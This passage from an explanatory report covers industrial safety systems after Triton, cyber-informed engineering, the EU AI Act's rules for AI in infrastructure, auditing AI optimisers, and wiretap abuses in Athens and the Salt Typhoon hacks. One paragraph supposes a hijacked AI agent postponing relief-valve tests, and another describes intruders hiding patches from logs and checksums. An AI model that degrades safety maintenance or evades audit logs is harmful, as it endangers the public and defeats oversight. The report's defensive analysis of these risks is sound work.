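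Schneider released a corrected controller in June 2018, but older ones were still in use nearly four years later. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) notes that the same safety device was installed at about 18,000 other sites, although the attackers would have had to adapt the malware for each new target.

### Protection that doesn't run on software

After Triton, plant owners had several physical measures to choose from. They do quite different jobs:

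| Measure | What it does | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Lets gas or liquid out when pressure overcomes a spring | Corrosion, a blocked pipe, or more gas than it was sized for |
| Mechanical governor | Cuts the steam when spinning weights show that a turbine is too fast | Wear, or an owner who replaces it with electronics |
| Key switch | Blocks new programs until someone turns a key at the controller | A key left in the wrong position |
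| One-way gateway | Lets readings out of the safety network but nothing in | A forgotten second connection, or a laptop someone carries in |
| Analogue backup | Runs or stops equipment with relays, gauges and hand valves | Missing spare parts, or staff who have never used it |

A relief valve responds directly to pressure. If a spring pushes on a disc of 20 square centimetres with a force of 2,000 newtons, the disc lifts when the pressure reaches 10 bar, whatever the sensors report. A mechanical governor responds directly to a turbine's speed. The outward force on its weights grows with the square of the speed, so when the turbine runs 10% too fast, the force is 21% higher, enough to release a latch and shut the steam valve. Many newer turbines use electronic speed sensors instead because they are more precise and easier to test, but replacing the governor removes a protection that an intruder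 on the network can't reach.

A key switch and a one-way gateway protect less, because neither can stop a bad program that is already on the controller. The key is the cheaper of the two and would probably have kept Triton off the controllers, but it had been left in the "program" position, which saves engineers a walk to the cabinet. The FBI recommends an alarm in the control room whenever a key is in that position, regular checks of who holds the keys, and a one-way gateway for any application that needs readings from the safety system.

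Relays, which are electrically operated switches, are an older alternative to a programmable safety controller. Engineers can wire a few of them so that high pressure in a vessel cuts the feed. Jeffries and colleagues note that safety systems built this way carry less risk of cyberattack. Changing the rule means rewiring the cabinet, which protects against intruders but also makes legitimate changes harder. This is practical for one vessel. A refinery with hundreds of shutdown rules, some depending on a dozen readings, would need cabinets full of relays that few technicians still know how to maintain. An owner could reserve relays for preventing the few accidents that would kill people.

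Relief valves have limits too. *Reliability Under Pressure* (Drennen and Classen, 2018) stresses that engineers should count on a relief valve only if it has been properly designed, installed and maintained. Engineers usually size a valve for one fault at a time, since two unrelated faults rarely coincide. An attacker who controls the whole plant can cause several faults at once, so the one-in-100 figure may be too optimistic in an attack.

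The valve's maintenance schedule is also on a computer, so an attacker could make the valve less reliable without touching it. Suppose relief valves seize at a rate of 0.02 a year. Annual tests keep the average chance of failure at 0.01, as calculated above. If a hijacked AI agent postpones the test until five years have passed, the average over that time is 0.05, and an attack on the plant becomes five times as likely to burst the vessel. A paper list of test dates, kept by the person responsible for the valves, would be a good enough defence.

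### Starting from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, a method for deciding where such protection is worth its cost. It assumes a skilled and patient attacker will get in. The company first picks the few outcomes it could not survive, such as the destruction of a turbine that would take two years to replace. It then maps everything the turbine depends on, including suppliers and contractors with remote access. Next, a team plans the attack as an intruder would. Finally, engineers change the plant so the attack can't produce that outcome, perhaps by putting back a mechanical governor.

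The order matters because most security programmes start with a list of software flaws, and a company can work through a long list without protecting the turbine. But the method covers only the outcomes the company thinks of, and it requires experts in both engineering and hacking, whom a small waterworks can't hire. Even so, two operators there could spend an afternoon asking which pump or valve could hurt the town most and whether anything other than software limits it.

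The US Congress took up a similar idea in the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which it passed in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid prompted the law. Crews there had restored power within hours by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand, and the sponsors worried that American grids would be harder to recover because they were more automated. The law set up a two-year pilot in which national laboratories and volunteer utilities would study ways to isolate the most critical grid equipment, including the use of analogue devices and physical controls.

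The law's main visible result is a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, which the Department of Energy published in June 2022 with contributions from a task force set up under the law. The strategy encourages universities, manufacturers and utilities to build in such protection from the design stage, but it does not require any utility to install a simpler backup. There is little public evidence of how many utilities have installed one because of the law, or of how such backups have performed in a real attack.

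Simpler backups also suit some parts of the grid better than others. A crew can close a substation switch by hand, but solar farms and batteries connect to the grid through electronic converters that adjust their output many times a second, too fast for anyone to do manually.

### Where no valve marks the safe state

Some engineers conclude that physics is the only control that can't be hacked, which is nearly right for a pressure vessel. Cary and Cebul claim more narrowly that a mechanical device with no network connection is not vulnerable to cyberattack, and a relief valve is such a device. It works because a single quantity, pressure, separates safe from dangerous, and because venting the gas through a safe route ends the danger. Many kinds of infrastructure have neither a single quantity that marks the danger nor a simple release that ends it.

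An electricity grid is safe only while supply matches demand, and no single device can measure that and correct it. Physics does give operators a little time. The heavy rotors in power stations store energy, which slows the change in frequency when supply suddenly drops. On a 60-hertz grid that loses 10% of its supply, and whose rotors store enough energy to carry the full load for four seconds, the frequency at first falls by

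$$\frac{60 \times 0.10}{2 \times 4} = 0.75 \text{ hertz per second}$$

Without a response, the grid's frequency would be one hertz too low in under a second and a half. If it falls much further, power stations disconnect to protect their turbines, which worsens the shortage for everyone else. Relays can disconnect some customers first, which helps the grid but leaves those customers without power. Modern relays are often programmable, and the attackers who blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016 also tried and failed to disrupt the grid's protection.

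Many American traffic signals contain a separate device that monitors the lamps and switches the junction to flashing red if two conflicting directions both turn green. This would stop an attacker, or an AI making a mistake, from directing cars into each other. No physical stop covers a whole city, so either could still time the signals so badly that ambulances can't get through, even if the signals at each junction are legal.

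Payments have no physical state, so a mechanical device such as a spring can't respond differently to a fraudulent transfer and a genuine one. Both are just records. Banks rely instead on transfer limits, delays and second approvals, which are rules in software or in people's habits. They can make some of these rules partly physical, for example by keeping the key that approves large transfers on a device in a safe, although someone still has to judge whether to open the safe. The thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 might have found such a safeguard harder to get past than the token they used from an engineer's computer.

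Shutting a system down can also cause harm. Petro Rabigh could close its valves and lose ten days of production, but a hospital can't simply turn off its ventilators, and a town whose water pumps stop may have less than a day's supply in its tower. HSE points out that some industrial processes also need continued action to stay safe, such as emergency cooling, and that this depends on power and other supplies that can fail. An attacker who can't make such a system explode may do as much damage by falsely triggering its protective shutdown.

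Owners of these systems need a reduced service they can keep running without the main computers. A waterworks could keep one pump that staff can run by hand, and a city could train police officers to direct traffic at the junctions nearest its hospitals. An AI that balances a grid needs both a stop button and a backup that can balance the grid as soon as the AI stops.

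## The EU AI Act and other rules for AI in infrastructure

Few laws require the owner of an AI system in infrastructure to fit a stop button or keep a backup. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will be the main exception. It places duties on companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems and on organisations that use them. But these duties have not taken effect yet, and they will cover only a narrow set of infrastructure systems. Most other rules are voluntary or require very little.

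### When the duties start

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Those uses include critical infrastructure, which National Law Review lists among the postponed categories. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

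A system already in use on 2 December 2027 stays outside the Act until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private utility could therefore buy an AI system in November 2027 and avoid the Act's duties as long as the design does not change significantly. That would suit engineers who prefer not to change their systems, but it could also make a supplier hesitate over a security fix that requires a redesign.

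### Which systems count

Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count an AI system only if its user is an operator that an EU country has designated as critical under a 2022 directive. The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that the same system at a waterworks without that designation falls outside the Act. Operators don't have to tell their suppliers that they have been designated, so an outsider may not know whether the Act applies to a particular plant.

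In the Commission's reading, a safety component must also directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity against something that could injure people or damage property. This excludes AI that only informs, organises or optimises, and AI used solely for cybersecurity. The Commission's reading also excludes safety components in nuclear energy production, which other laws govern.

The draft's examples draw fine distinctions. AI that adjusts traffic lights counts, but AI that only analyses traffic does not. AI that looks for anomalies to support decisions about grid stability counts, but AI that warns a control room of a coming outage does not, because operators have other safeguards. The Commission reasons that a false warning would not cause an outage, but a missing warning is more dangerous. FirstEnergy's alarm program also only informed its operators, and its failure to issue alarms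 contributed to the 2003 blackout.

Under the draft, an AI system is also less likely to count as a safety component if an independent backup device would prevent the harm. This gives owners a good reason to install such devices, but if the AI then falls outside the Act, the Act doesn't require anyone to inspect the backup either.

The amended Act appears broader than the Commission's draft guidelines, which came out two months earlier. It exempts AI used only for optimisation or convenience, unless the system's failure would endanger health and safety. For example, chlorine protects the people who drink the water, not the pipes, so the draft's test might leave out an AI that controls the chlorine dose, while the amended Act would probably include it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidelines are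 not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

### A pump optimiser under the Act

Suppose a designated city waterworks buys an AI optimiser that sets its pump speeds every 15 minutes. If the optimiser only saves electricity, and ordinary controllers independently keep the pressure within limits, the optimiser is probably outside the Act. If the supplier also sells it as a way to detect burst mains and shut off the pumps before a street floods, that protective function would probably make it high-risk.

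The supplier would then carry most of the duties, and the waterworks would have to follow the instructions, assign competent staff and monitor the system:

| Duty | What it means for the optimiser | What an auditor could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The supplier identifies foreseeable hazards, reduces them and tests the result | Whether the supplier considered a stuck pressure sensor, and how the optimiser performed with one |
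| Logging | The optimiser records events automatically, and the supplier and waterworks keep the logs they hold for at least six months | One night's log, compared with readings from the pumps' own meters |
| Human oversight | Trained staff can override the optimiser or bring it to a safe stop | A drill in which an operator stops it while pump commands are queued |
| Robustness | The optimiser tolerates faults and errors, for example by switching to a backup | A test with frozen and missing readings |
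| Cybersecurity | The supplier guards against tampering with the optimiser and its training data | Access lists, the results of test attacks, and proof of repairs |
| Incident reports | The supplier reports serious incidents to the national authority | The waterworks' fault records, compared with the reports |

Six months is a short time to keep a log. If someone used the optimiser to hide a worn valve, staff might not find the problem until the valve's annual test, when the relevant entries could be gone. Storage is cheap, so the waterworks should keep its logs for several years.

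The oversight duty requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. This requirement is probably the weakest of the duties, since training does not prevent the bias. A drill in which staff stop the system is better evidence of control than a certificate showing that they attended a course.

Suppliers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, but only two if it causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the optimiser cut off a district's water for six hours and the supply then returned, the disruption would be hard to call irreversible. The supplier might not have to report it under the AI Act unless it seriously harmed people, property or the environment. Other EU law could still require the waterworks to report it.

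Under certain conditions, the Omnibus lets a supplier meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the EU's general security rules for digital products. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but an auditor should still check that the tests included attacks on the AI, such as corrupting its training data.

If the optimiser relies on another company's model, the optimiser's supplier and that company must agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs. The waterworks could ask whether the agreement includes notice of model updates. Without notice, the supplier may not know that its own tests are out of date.

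Suppliers of infrastructure AI assess their own compliance, so the optimiser can go on sale without an outside examiner's approval. National authorities can demand documents afterwards and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Omnibus put the EU's AI Office in charge of many systems whose maker also built the underlying model, but left infrastructure to national authorities. The quality of supervision may therefore vary a good deal between countries.

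### Rules elsewhere and who can enforce them

Outside the AI Act, the most detailed instruments tend to be the ones nobody can enforce:

| Instrument | What it asks for | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Principles from CISA and its partners, 2025 | Testing, logs, human involvement and a way back to ordinary control | Nobody |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act, 2025 | A risk management policy | Unclear, since the Act sets no penalty |
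| New York's audit, 2026 | An account of the AI that utilities use | The state regulator |
| US water cybersecurity policy, 2023 | Security checks during routine inspections | Nobody, since its withdrawal |
| Nuclear licensing | Evidence that the plant remains safe | The national regulator, which can refuse approval |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024 | Planned and tested transfers of control | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it |

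The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 has four principles: understand AI, decide whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The agencies advise owners to define thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control, and to log the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of staff and other machines. They acknowledge that AI decisions can be hard to trace, which complicates audits, and that most technical standards for AI suit office IT better than plants. The guidance is voluntary, as is the 2026 guidance on AI agents, but a utility can make parts of it binding on a supplier by contract, such as the right to turn off AI features.

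As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to test a fallback plan and review it every year. An amendment removed the shutdown requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*.

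The enacted version, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy, which the user writes after the AI has started work and doesn't have to file with anyone. The duty applies to AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", but the Act doesn't define that term, so it is unclear whether changing a pump's speed qualifies. The standards it recommends include "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI in organisations.

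The Montana Act's main purpose is to protect people's right to own and use computers. A county that wanted to require a stop button at a privately owned power plant might now have to show that the rule was "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored". The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI in infrastructure as an interest that could justify such a restriction, but the final version lists the written policy instead.

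On 17 September 2026, New York's regulators launched an audit to find out where gas, water and electric utilities use AI, citing the risks of a growing dependency (Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities there use AI for inspections, outage modelling and customer service, according to King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. The audit is too recent to judge by its findings, but it has more force than Montana's law because the regulator can order the utilities it oversees to answer. However, most New Yorkers get their water from municipal systems, which this regulator largely does not oversee.

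In March 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity during sanitary surveys, the periodic inspections they already conduct of public water systems. Three states sued, joined by two water industry associations. They argued that the EPA had bypassed the normal rulemaking procedure and that the policy would burden small systems. Critics also pointed out that sanitary inspectors are rarely trained in cybersecurity. A court suspended the policy in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

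States survey most community water systems about every three years, so the policy would have reached many of them before the attacks of July 2026. An inspector needs little training to ask whether a controller is connected to the internet or still has its default password. Nobody can know how many utilities would have fixed the problems inspectors found, and inspectors could have missed an undocumented modem. Still, the policy's withdrawal left American water systems without a routine outside check for the weaknesses that attackers later used.

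Nuclear regulators have the most power over how AI is used, because operators need their approval for changes that could affect safety. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the American, British and Canadian regulators did not rule out AI, but said that the scrutiny it receives should depend on the consequences of a failure and how independently the AI acts. An assistant that searches maintenance records would need fairly little evidence, while an AI that could shut down a reactor, or prevent a shutdown, would need much more.

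ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, covers whether people can observe the system's state and how control passes from the AI to a person or another system. To apply it to the pump optimiser, the utility would work out who can take over, how long that takes, and what the pumps do in the meantime. If the operator needs four minutes to take over and a burst main can flood a street in two minutes, the stop button is not enough. The utility could include a test of the handover in its purchase contract.

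### What an audit can show

An auditor can establish quite a lot about the optimiser. Logs exist or they don't, and an auditor can compare them with independent meters. The auditor can send a controller an absurd setpoint on a test bench and see whether it refuses, or ask an operator to stop the optimiser at three in the morning. (Auditors of surveillance systems also need independent records, because a log shows only what someone set it to record.)

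An auditor will find it much harder to establish how a large AI model will behave in conditions nobody has tested. If the optimiser uses 20 readings and the auditor divides each into ten ranges, there are $10^{20}$ combinations. Testing each once, at a million tests a second, would take more than three million years. Most combinations never occur, and a good auditor would concentrate on dangerous ones, such as a burst main during a drought. But the auditor has to guess which unusual conditions matter, and the model may respond very differently to two that look alike.

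Audit results also go out of date when the supplier updates the model. An auditor looking for a one-in-1,000 mistake needs about 3,000 decisions, as in a trial of an updated model. The optimiser makes 96 a day, so collecting them from normal operation takes about 31 days. If the supplier updates the model every month, each version will be replaced at about the time the auditor finishes testing it. Simulations would be quicker, but their results are only as reliable as their representation of the plant.

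The AI Act requires a new assessment when a system is substantially modified. A supplier of a system that keeps learning can describe the expected changes in advance and have the initial assessment cover them. Basing reassessment on how substantial a change is works better than a rule based on version numbers, and CIP-010, the grid's change-control standard, is moving in the same direction. In practice, though, the supplier makes the initial judgement about whether an update is substantial. It may get this wrong in good faith, because a small update can change how a model behaves in an emergency without noticeably changing its average performance.

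### The comparison with aircraft and reactors

Defenders of audits reply that regulators have never been able to predict everything a complex machine will do. Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to be extremely unlikely, which engineers commonly interpret as no more than one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long to test one aircraft, so regulators instead examine how engineers developed the software, what limits they placed on it, and what happens when a part fails. Commercial flying has become very safe under this system.

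Nuclear regulators also plan for software faults that testing has missed. Sizewell B, a British reactor that started up in 1995, has a computer-based protection system and a second one that uses magnetic logic instead of software. The regulator didn't need to know every way the computer might fail, because the second system could shut down the reactor in many of the same emergencies.

This reply is good, but it supports auditing the equipment around an AI more than auditing the AI itself. Aviation engineers have to trace critical code to written requirements and test every decision in the most critical programs. They can't do the same with a neural network, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that no engineer wrote. An approved aircraft program also stays fixed until someone formally changes it.

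Even with these advantages, process checks can fail. During development of the 737 MAX, Boeing increased how far an automatic system could move the aircraft's stabiliser each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing, and its officials did not fully understand the change. The system relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Suppliers of infrastructure AI in the EU will also assess their own products, and will update them far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft.

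Auditors should therefore spend most of their time on controls that don't depend on predicting the model's behavior. If a separate controller enforces a pressure limit, a test of that limit remains valid when the supplier replaces the model, provided nobody has changed the controller or given the new model a way around it. Tests of the model still help decide whether it does its job well enough to keep, but they are a poor reason to remove the pressure limit.

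### Whether compliance displaces security

Some security specialists object that compliance takes time away from security. This is a real concern at a waterworks with two operators, where documenting an optimiser leaves less time to look for undocumented modems. Many of the controllers attacked in July 2026 were exposed to the internet, and documenting AI systems would not have disconnected them. Rules could also lead a supplier to describe a protective system as an "optimiser" to keep it outside the AI Act, or a utility to postpone a useful upgrade.

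The Act limits the burden on small utilities because many will never be designated as critical and most of the paperwork falls on suppliers. But suppliers will pass on the cost, and each customer pays more in a small market. If compliance costs €300,000 for one product, 300 customers would pay €1,000 each, while 20 would pay €15,000 each. The Omnibus lets smaller suppliers submit simplified documents and scales their quality-management duties to their size. A small utility designated as critical still has to find someone competent to oversee the AI and keep its logs, and these duties are not much lighter for a small town.

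Exempting small utilities from the rules saves them money but does not make their water safer. It would be better to ask them for a few checks that are also useful for security. A list of everything that can send commands to the pumps would show both a forgotten modem and an AI tool with too much access. A yearly drill in which staff stop the optimiser and run the pumps by hand would give an auditor something to observe and prepare the town for an attack that locks its operators out.

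## Wiretapping powers built into telephone networks

A stop button or manual override lets staff take control of a system, but it also gives control to anyone who gains unauthorized access to it. Telephone companies have had this problem since the 1990s, when governments began requiring them to build in a way for the police to listen to calls. In Athens, intruders used this function to tap the prime minister's phone. In the United States, other intruders copied information about the government's wiretaps. AI played no known part in either case, but the intruders in Athens bypassed approvals and logs, which owners who add AI to infrastructure also rely on.

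### How a legal wiretap works

Police once tapped a phone by attaching wires to its line. In a digital network, software in the telephone exchange copies the conversation and sends the copy to a line the police use. Engineers call this lawful interception. Normally, a law requires the carrier to build in the tapping function, a warrant authorises each use, and a management system switches on the tap and keeps a record of it.

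In the United States, the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA), passed by Congress in 1994, requires carriers to be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and deliver them to the government without exposing anyone else's. A tap inside the carrier's switching premises needs a court order or other legal authority, and a carrier employee must act to start it, so the police can't start one by themselves.

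CALEA doesn't let the police dictate how carriers design their equipment, and it doesn't cover "information services", which include messaging software. A carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key.

Europe has no single equivalent. A 1995 resolution of the EU's member governments listed what police forces wanted from telephone networks. EU telecoms law lets each country make support for interception a condition of running a network, and national laws impose that duty. A European standards body, ETSI, publishes common technical specifications, so a manufacturer can sell much the same tapping software in many countries. An exchange may therefore contain tapping software before its owner has any system for managing it, as happened in Greece.

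### The Athens wiretaps

Vodafone Greece used exchanges made by the Swedish company Ericsson. One component of Ericsson's interception software ran inside the exchange and made the taps, and staff entered each warrant in an optional management system. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reports that the tapping component arrived with a general software upgrade in early 2003. Vodafone had not bought the management system.

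In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, intruders installed software in three of the exchanges. Whenever one of about 100 chosen phones made or received a call, the exchange sent a copy of the conversation to one of 14 mobile phones the intruders had registered. Their targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists, and an employee of the US embassy.

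The intruders exploited a useful feature of the exchanges. Restarting one would cut off calls, including emergency calls, so Ericsson let engineers change its program while it ran. A patch replaces one instruction with a jump to a spare area of memory that holds the new instructions. The intruders patched 29 of the program's roughly 1,760 blocks in this way and hid the changes from the people who maintained the exchange:

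| What staff could have checked | What the intruders' software did |
|---|---|
| The exchange's list of tapped numbers | Kept its own numbers in a separate part of memory |
| The list of running program blocks | Left the blocks related to interception off the list |
| Checksums, which reveal altered code | Probably falsified them |
| The log of operators' commands | Turned off the log and its alarm when a harmless command ended in six spaces |

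The taps went unnoticed until the intruders, like the Triton attackers, exposed their own operation by mistake. On 24 January 2005 they made an error while updating their software. Text messages from another operator stopped arriving, and the exchange automatically reported a fault. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. The exchange regularly saved copies of its memory, and Ericsson's engineers found the tapped numbers in them.

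### How the evidence disappeared

Ericsson told Vodafone about the software on 4 March. Vodafone's technicians isolated it three days later, and on 8 March the chief executive ordered its removal. Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that the removal almost certainly alerted the intruders, who could then switch off their phones before investigators located them. But according to the timeline Prevelakis and Spinellis give, those phones made no calls after 4 March, so the intruders may have been alerted earlier.

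Vodafone still had a hard choice, because leaving the software running would have helped the police but also let strangers keep listening to the prime minister. The company went to the prime minister's office. A better plan would have been to tell the police and the Greek communications privacy authority first, then decide with them how long to leave the software running.

Routine procedures destroyed more evidence. Vodafone kept the exchange's command logs for only five days to leave space for billing records. In July, it upgraded two of the three servers that staff used to reach the exchange management system. The upgrade erased the servers' access logs, and Vodafone had kept no backups. It also destroyed the visitors' books for one exchange when their six-month retention period ended. The privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. Greek authorities issued an arrest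 warrant for a former US embassy official in 2015, but no court has established who was responsible.

### What an audit would have found

An auditor of wiretaps normally compares two lists. If $T$ is the set of numbers the exchange is tapping and $W$ is the set that staff have entered with a warrant, then

$$\text{unauthorised taps} = T \setminus W$$

which means every number in $T$ that is not in $W$. At Vodafone, $W$ didn't exist. The management system would have supplied it and made the taps harder to hide. However, the auditor would still have had to get $T$ from the exchange, and the intruders had already altered what the exchange reported about itself. They might well have falsified this list too.

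The auditor needs a record that the intruders can't change. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest analysing call records, because each call to or from a tapped phone coincided with a call to one of the intruders' phones. Such a pattern would stand out. Suppose an ordinary phone receives 20 calls at random times over a 16-hour day. The chance that one of them starts within a second of a given moment is about

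$$\frac{20 \times 2}{57{,}600} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}440}$$

The chance of this happening with all five of another phone's calls that day is about one in 6,000 trillion. A carrier with 5 million phones has 25 trillion pairs to compare, so it would get a false match about once every 250 days. Real networks would produce more false matches, because voicemail and call forwarding create the same pattern, but staff could exclude those. The analysis would fail if the intruders kept the copied calls out of the billing records, so the billing records should be kept on a separate computer.

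An AI agent's log needs the same kind of check, against readings from meters that the agent can't alter.

### Salt Typhoon

On 13 November 2024, the FBI and CISA announced that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government had broken into several American telecoms companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records, accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the group, known as Salt Typhoon, reached at least nine carriers and their wiretap request systems over two years.

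It is less clear whether the hackers used those systems to listen to calls. The FBI's statements mention only copying, but Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that access to the interception systems let the hackers directly target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during their campaign. No official account explains how, so Athens remains the clearer example of intruders using the tapping function itself.

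Copying the requests could do serious damage on its own. A foreign intelligence service that learns which phone numbers the FBI is monitoring can work out which of its agents are under suspicion, then warn them or cut contact.

On 17 February 2026, the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance, and it later classed the breach as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The system held records of whom surveillance targets had contacted, but not what they said. The intruders got in through a third party and exposed targets' phone numbers. China is suspected, according to press reports, but Nextgov/FCW could not confirm a link.

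### Weaknesses that carriers already knew about

The Salt Typhoon hackers used publicly known vulnerabilities and other avoidable weaknesses, according to *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), an order from the US communications regulator, the FCC. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes how CISA commissioned a report in June 2022 that warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks, then withheld it for four years.

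Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing the report in 2022 would have given Congress time to require security standards that prevented the intrusions. That is possible, but the hackers did not get in through SS7, an old signalling system that was one of the weaknesses the report identified. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 only for some early reconnaissance.

T-Mobile fared better than most carriers. After months of searching for suspicious activity, its cybersecurity chief and three colleagues found a compromised system at a data centre in Washington state and physically cut its cable (SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026)). Cutting a cable works even if the intruder has altered every command on the machine, but a carrier can do this only if the rest of its network can run without it.

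A congressional investigation in August 2026 found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite federal crackdowns. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times said the claims lacked a factual basis (Chen, 2026, *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*). A route shows only that traffic crossed a network, so it is weak evidence that the network's owner helped the hackers.

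American regulators have since disagreed about what CALEA requires. In January 2025, the FCC ruled that carriers' duty to prevent unauthorised taps obliged them to secure their networks, and that they were unlikely to meet this duty without basic measures such as replacing default passwords. In November 2025, under new leadership, the FCC withdrew the ruling. It argued that the duty covers live interception within a carrier's switching premises, not stored data or the whole network, and that the ruling was too vague for carriers to know what to fix first. It relied instead on carriers' voluntary promises to patch faster and tighten access.

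The FCC's narrower reading fits the wording of the 1994 Act fairly well. It is less convincing as policy, because intruders can move from an office network to the switches. Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, objected that companies have few incentives to fix such weaknesses. Outsiders also have trouble checking the companies' promises. One senator asked AT&T and Verizon in June 2025 for documents showing that the hackers were gone, and complained in November that neither had provided them.

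### Judges and ministers

Legal controls on wiretapping developed mainly because governments had abused the practice. In 1975 and 1976, a US Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. It found that the FBI had tapped Martin Luther King's phones, and that for 30 years telegraph companies had given the government copies of international telegrams without a warrant. Near the end of that period, National Security Agency analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month.

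Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which requires the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. By the end of 2012 it had refused about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. Critics call the court a rubber stamp, while defenders reply that the judges get weak applications changed or withdrawn before ruling.

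The refusal rate can't settle this, but the process has a weakness, because a judge who hears from only one side can't easily tell what it has left out. For example, the court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in them.

In Britain, ministers used to authorise interception alone, but under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 a senior judge must also approve the minister's decision before the tap starts. In urgent cases the tap can start first, but the judge must review the decision within three working days and can cancel it. The second approval protects against a minister who wants to monitor a rival, but the minister and the judge both rely on what the agency tells them. In 2023, a tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully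 held surveillance data for years without properly informing the judges who approved its warrants. Ministers had failed to follow up warnings. Two approvals based on the same incomplete information can fail together, as can two safety controllers that share a sensor.

### What audits changed at the FBI

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The FISA court approves the rules for a year at a time. Messages between those foreigners and Americans go into the same databases, which FBI staff can search for an American by name.

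In May 2023, the government released a court opinion from the previous year that described about 278,000 improper FBI searches of surveillance data. FBI staff had looked up people arrested at protests after the murder of George Floyd, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers could find such searches because the FBI's systems recorded them.

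By the time the public learned of this, the FBI had already changed its procedures. From 2021, staff had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, which had previously been included by default. A lawyer had to approve large batches of searches, and staff had to write down a reason for looking up an American. The FBI's auditors found that the share of searches following the rules rose from 82% to 96%. According to the government's annual figures, searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year and 57,000 the year after.

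The change to the search screen probably explains much of the drop, because staff had often searched the data without meaning to. It was also cheap and didn't rely on everyone remembering their training. But the figures include only actions the system logs as searches. In 2024, reviewers discovered that a filter in an FBI system let staff pick out a particular person's communications without this being logged as a search. This required no break-in, because the log's designers hadn't set it to record use of the filter.

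Congress wrote some of the new procedures into law in April 2024, but the House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement for searches about Americans in a 212 to 212 vote. The dispute was still unresolved when Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Collection continued because the court had approved another year of it in March, and the law lets such an approval remain in effect until it expires, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

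The government wants Congress to restore the power, possibly through the annual defence bill. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) criticises that plan because the incoming Democratic majority would be more likely to reform the programme. An expiry date is meant to force a debate about reform, but it puts less pressure on the government if the surveillance continues after the law expires.

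### Authorised users and intruders

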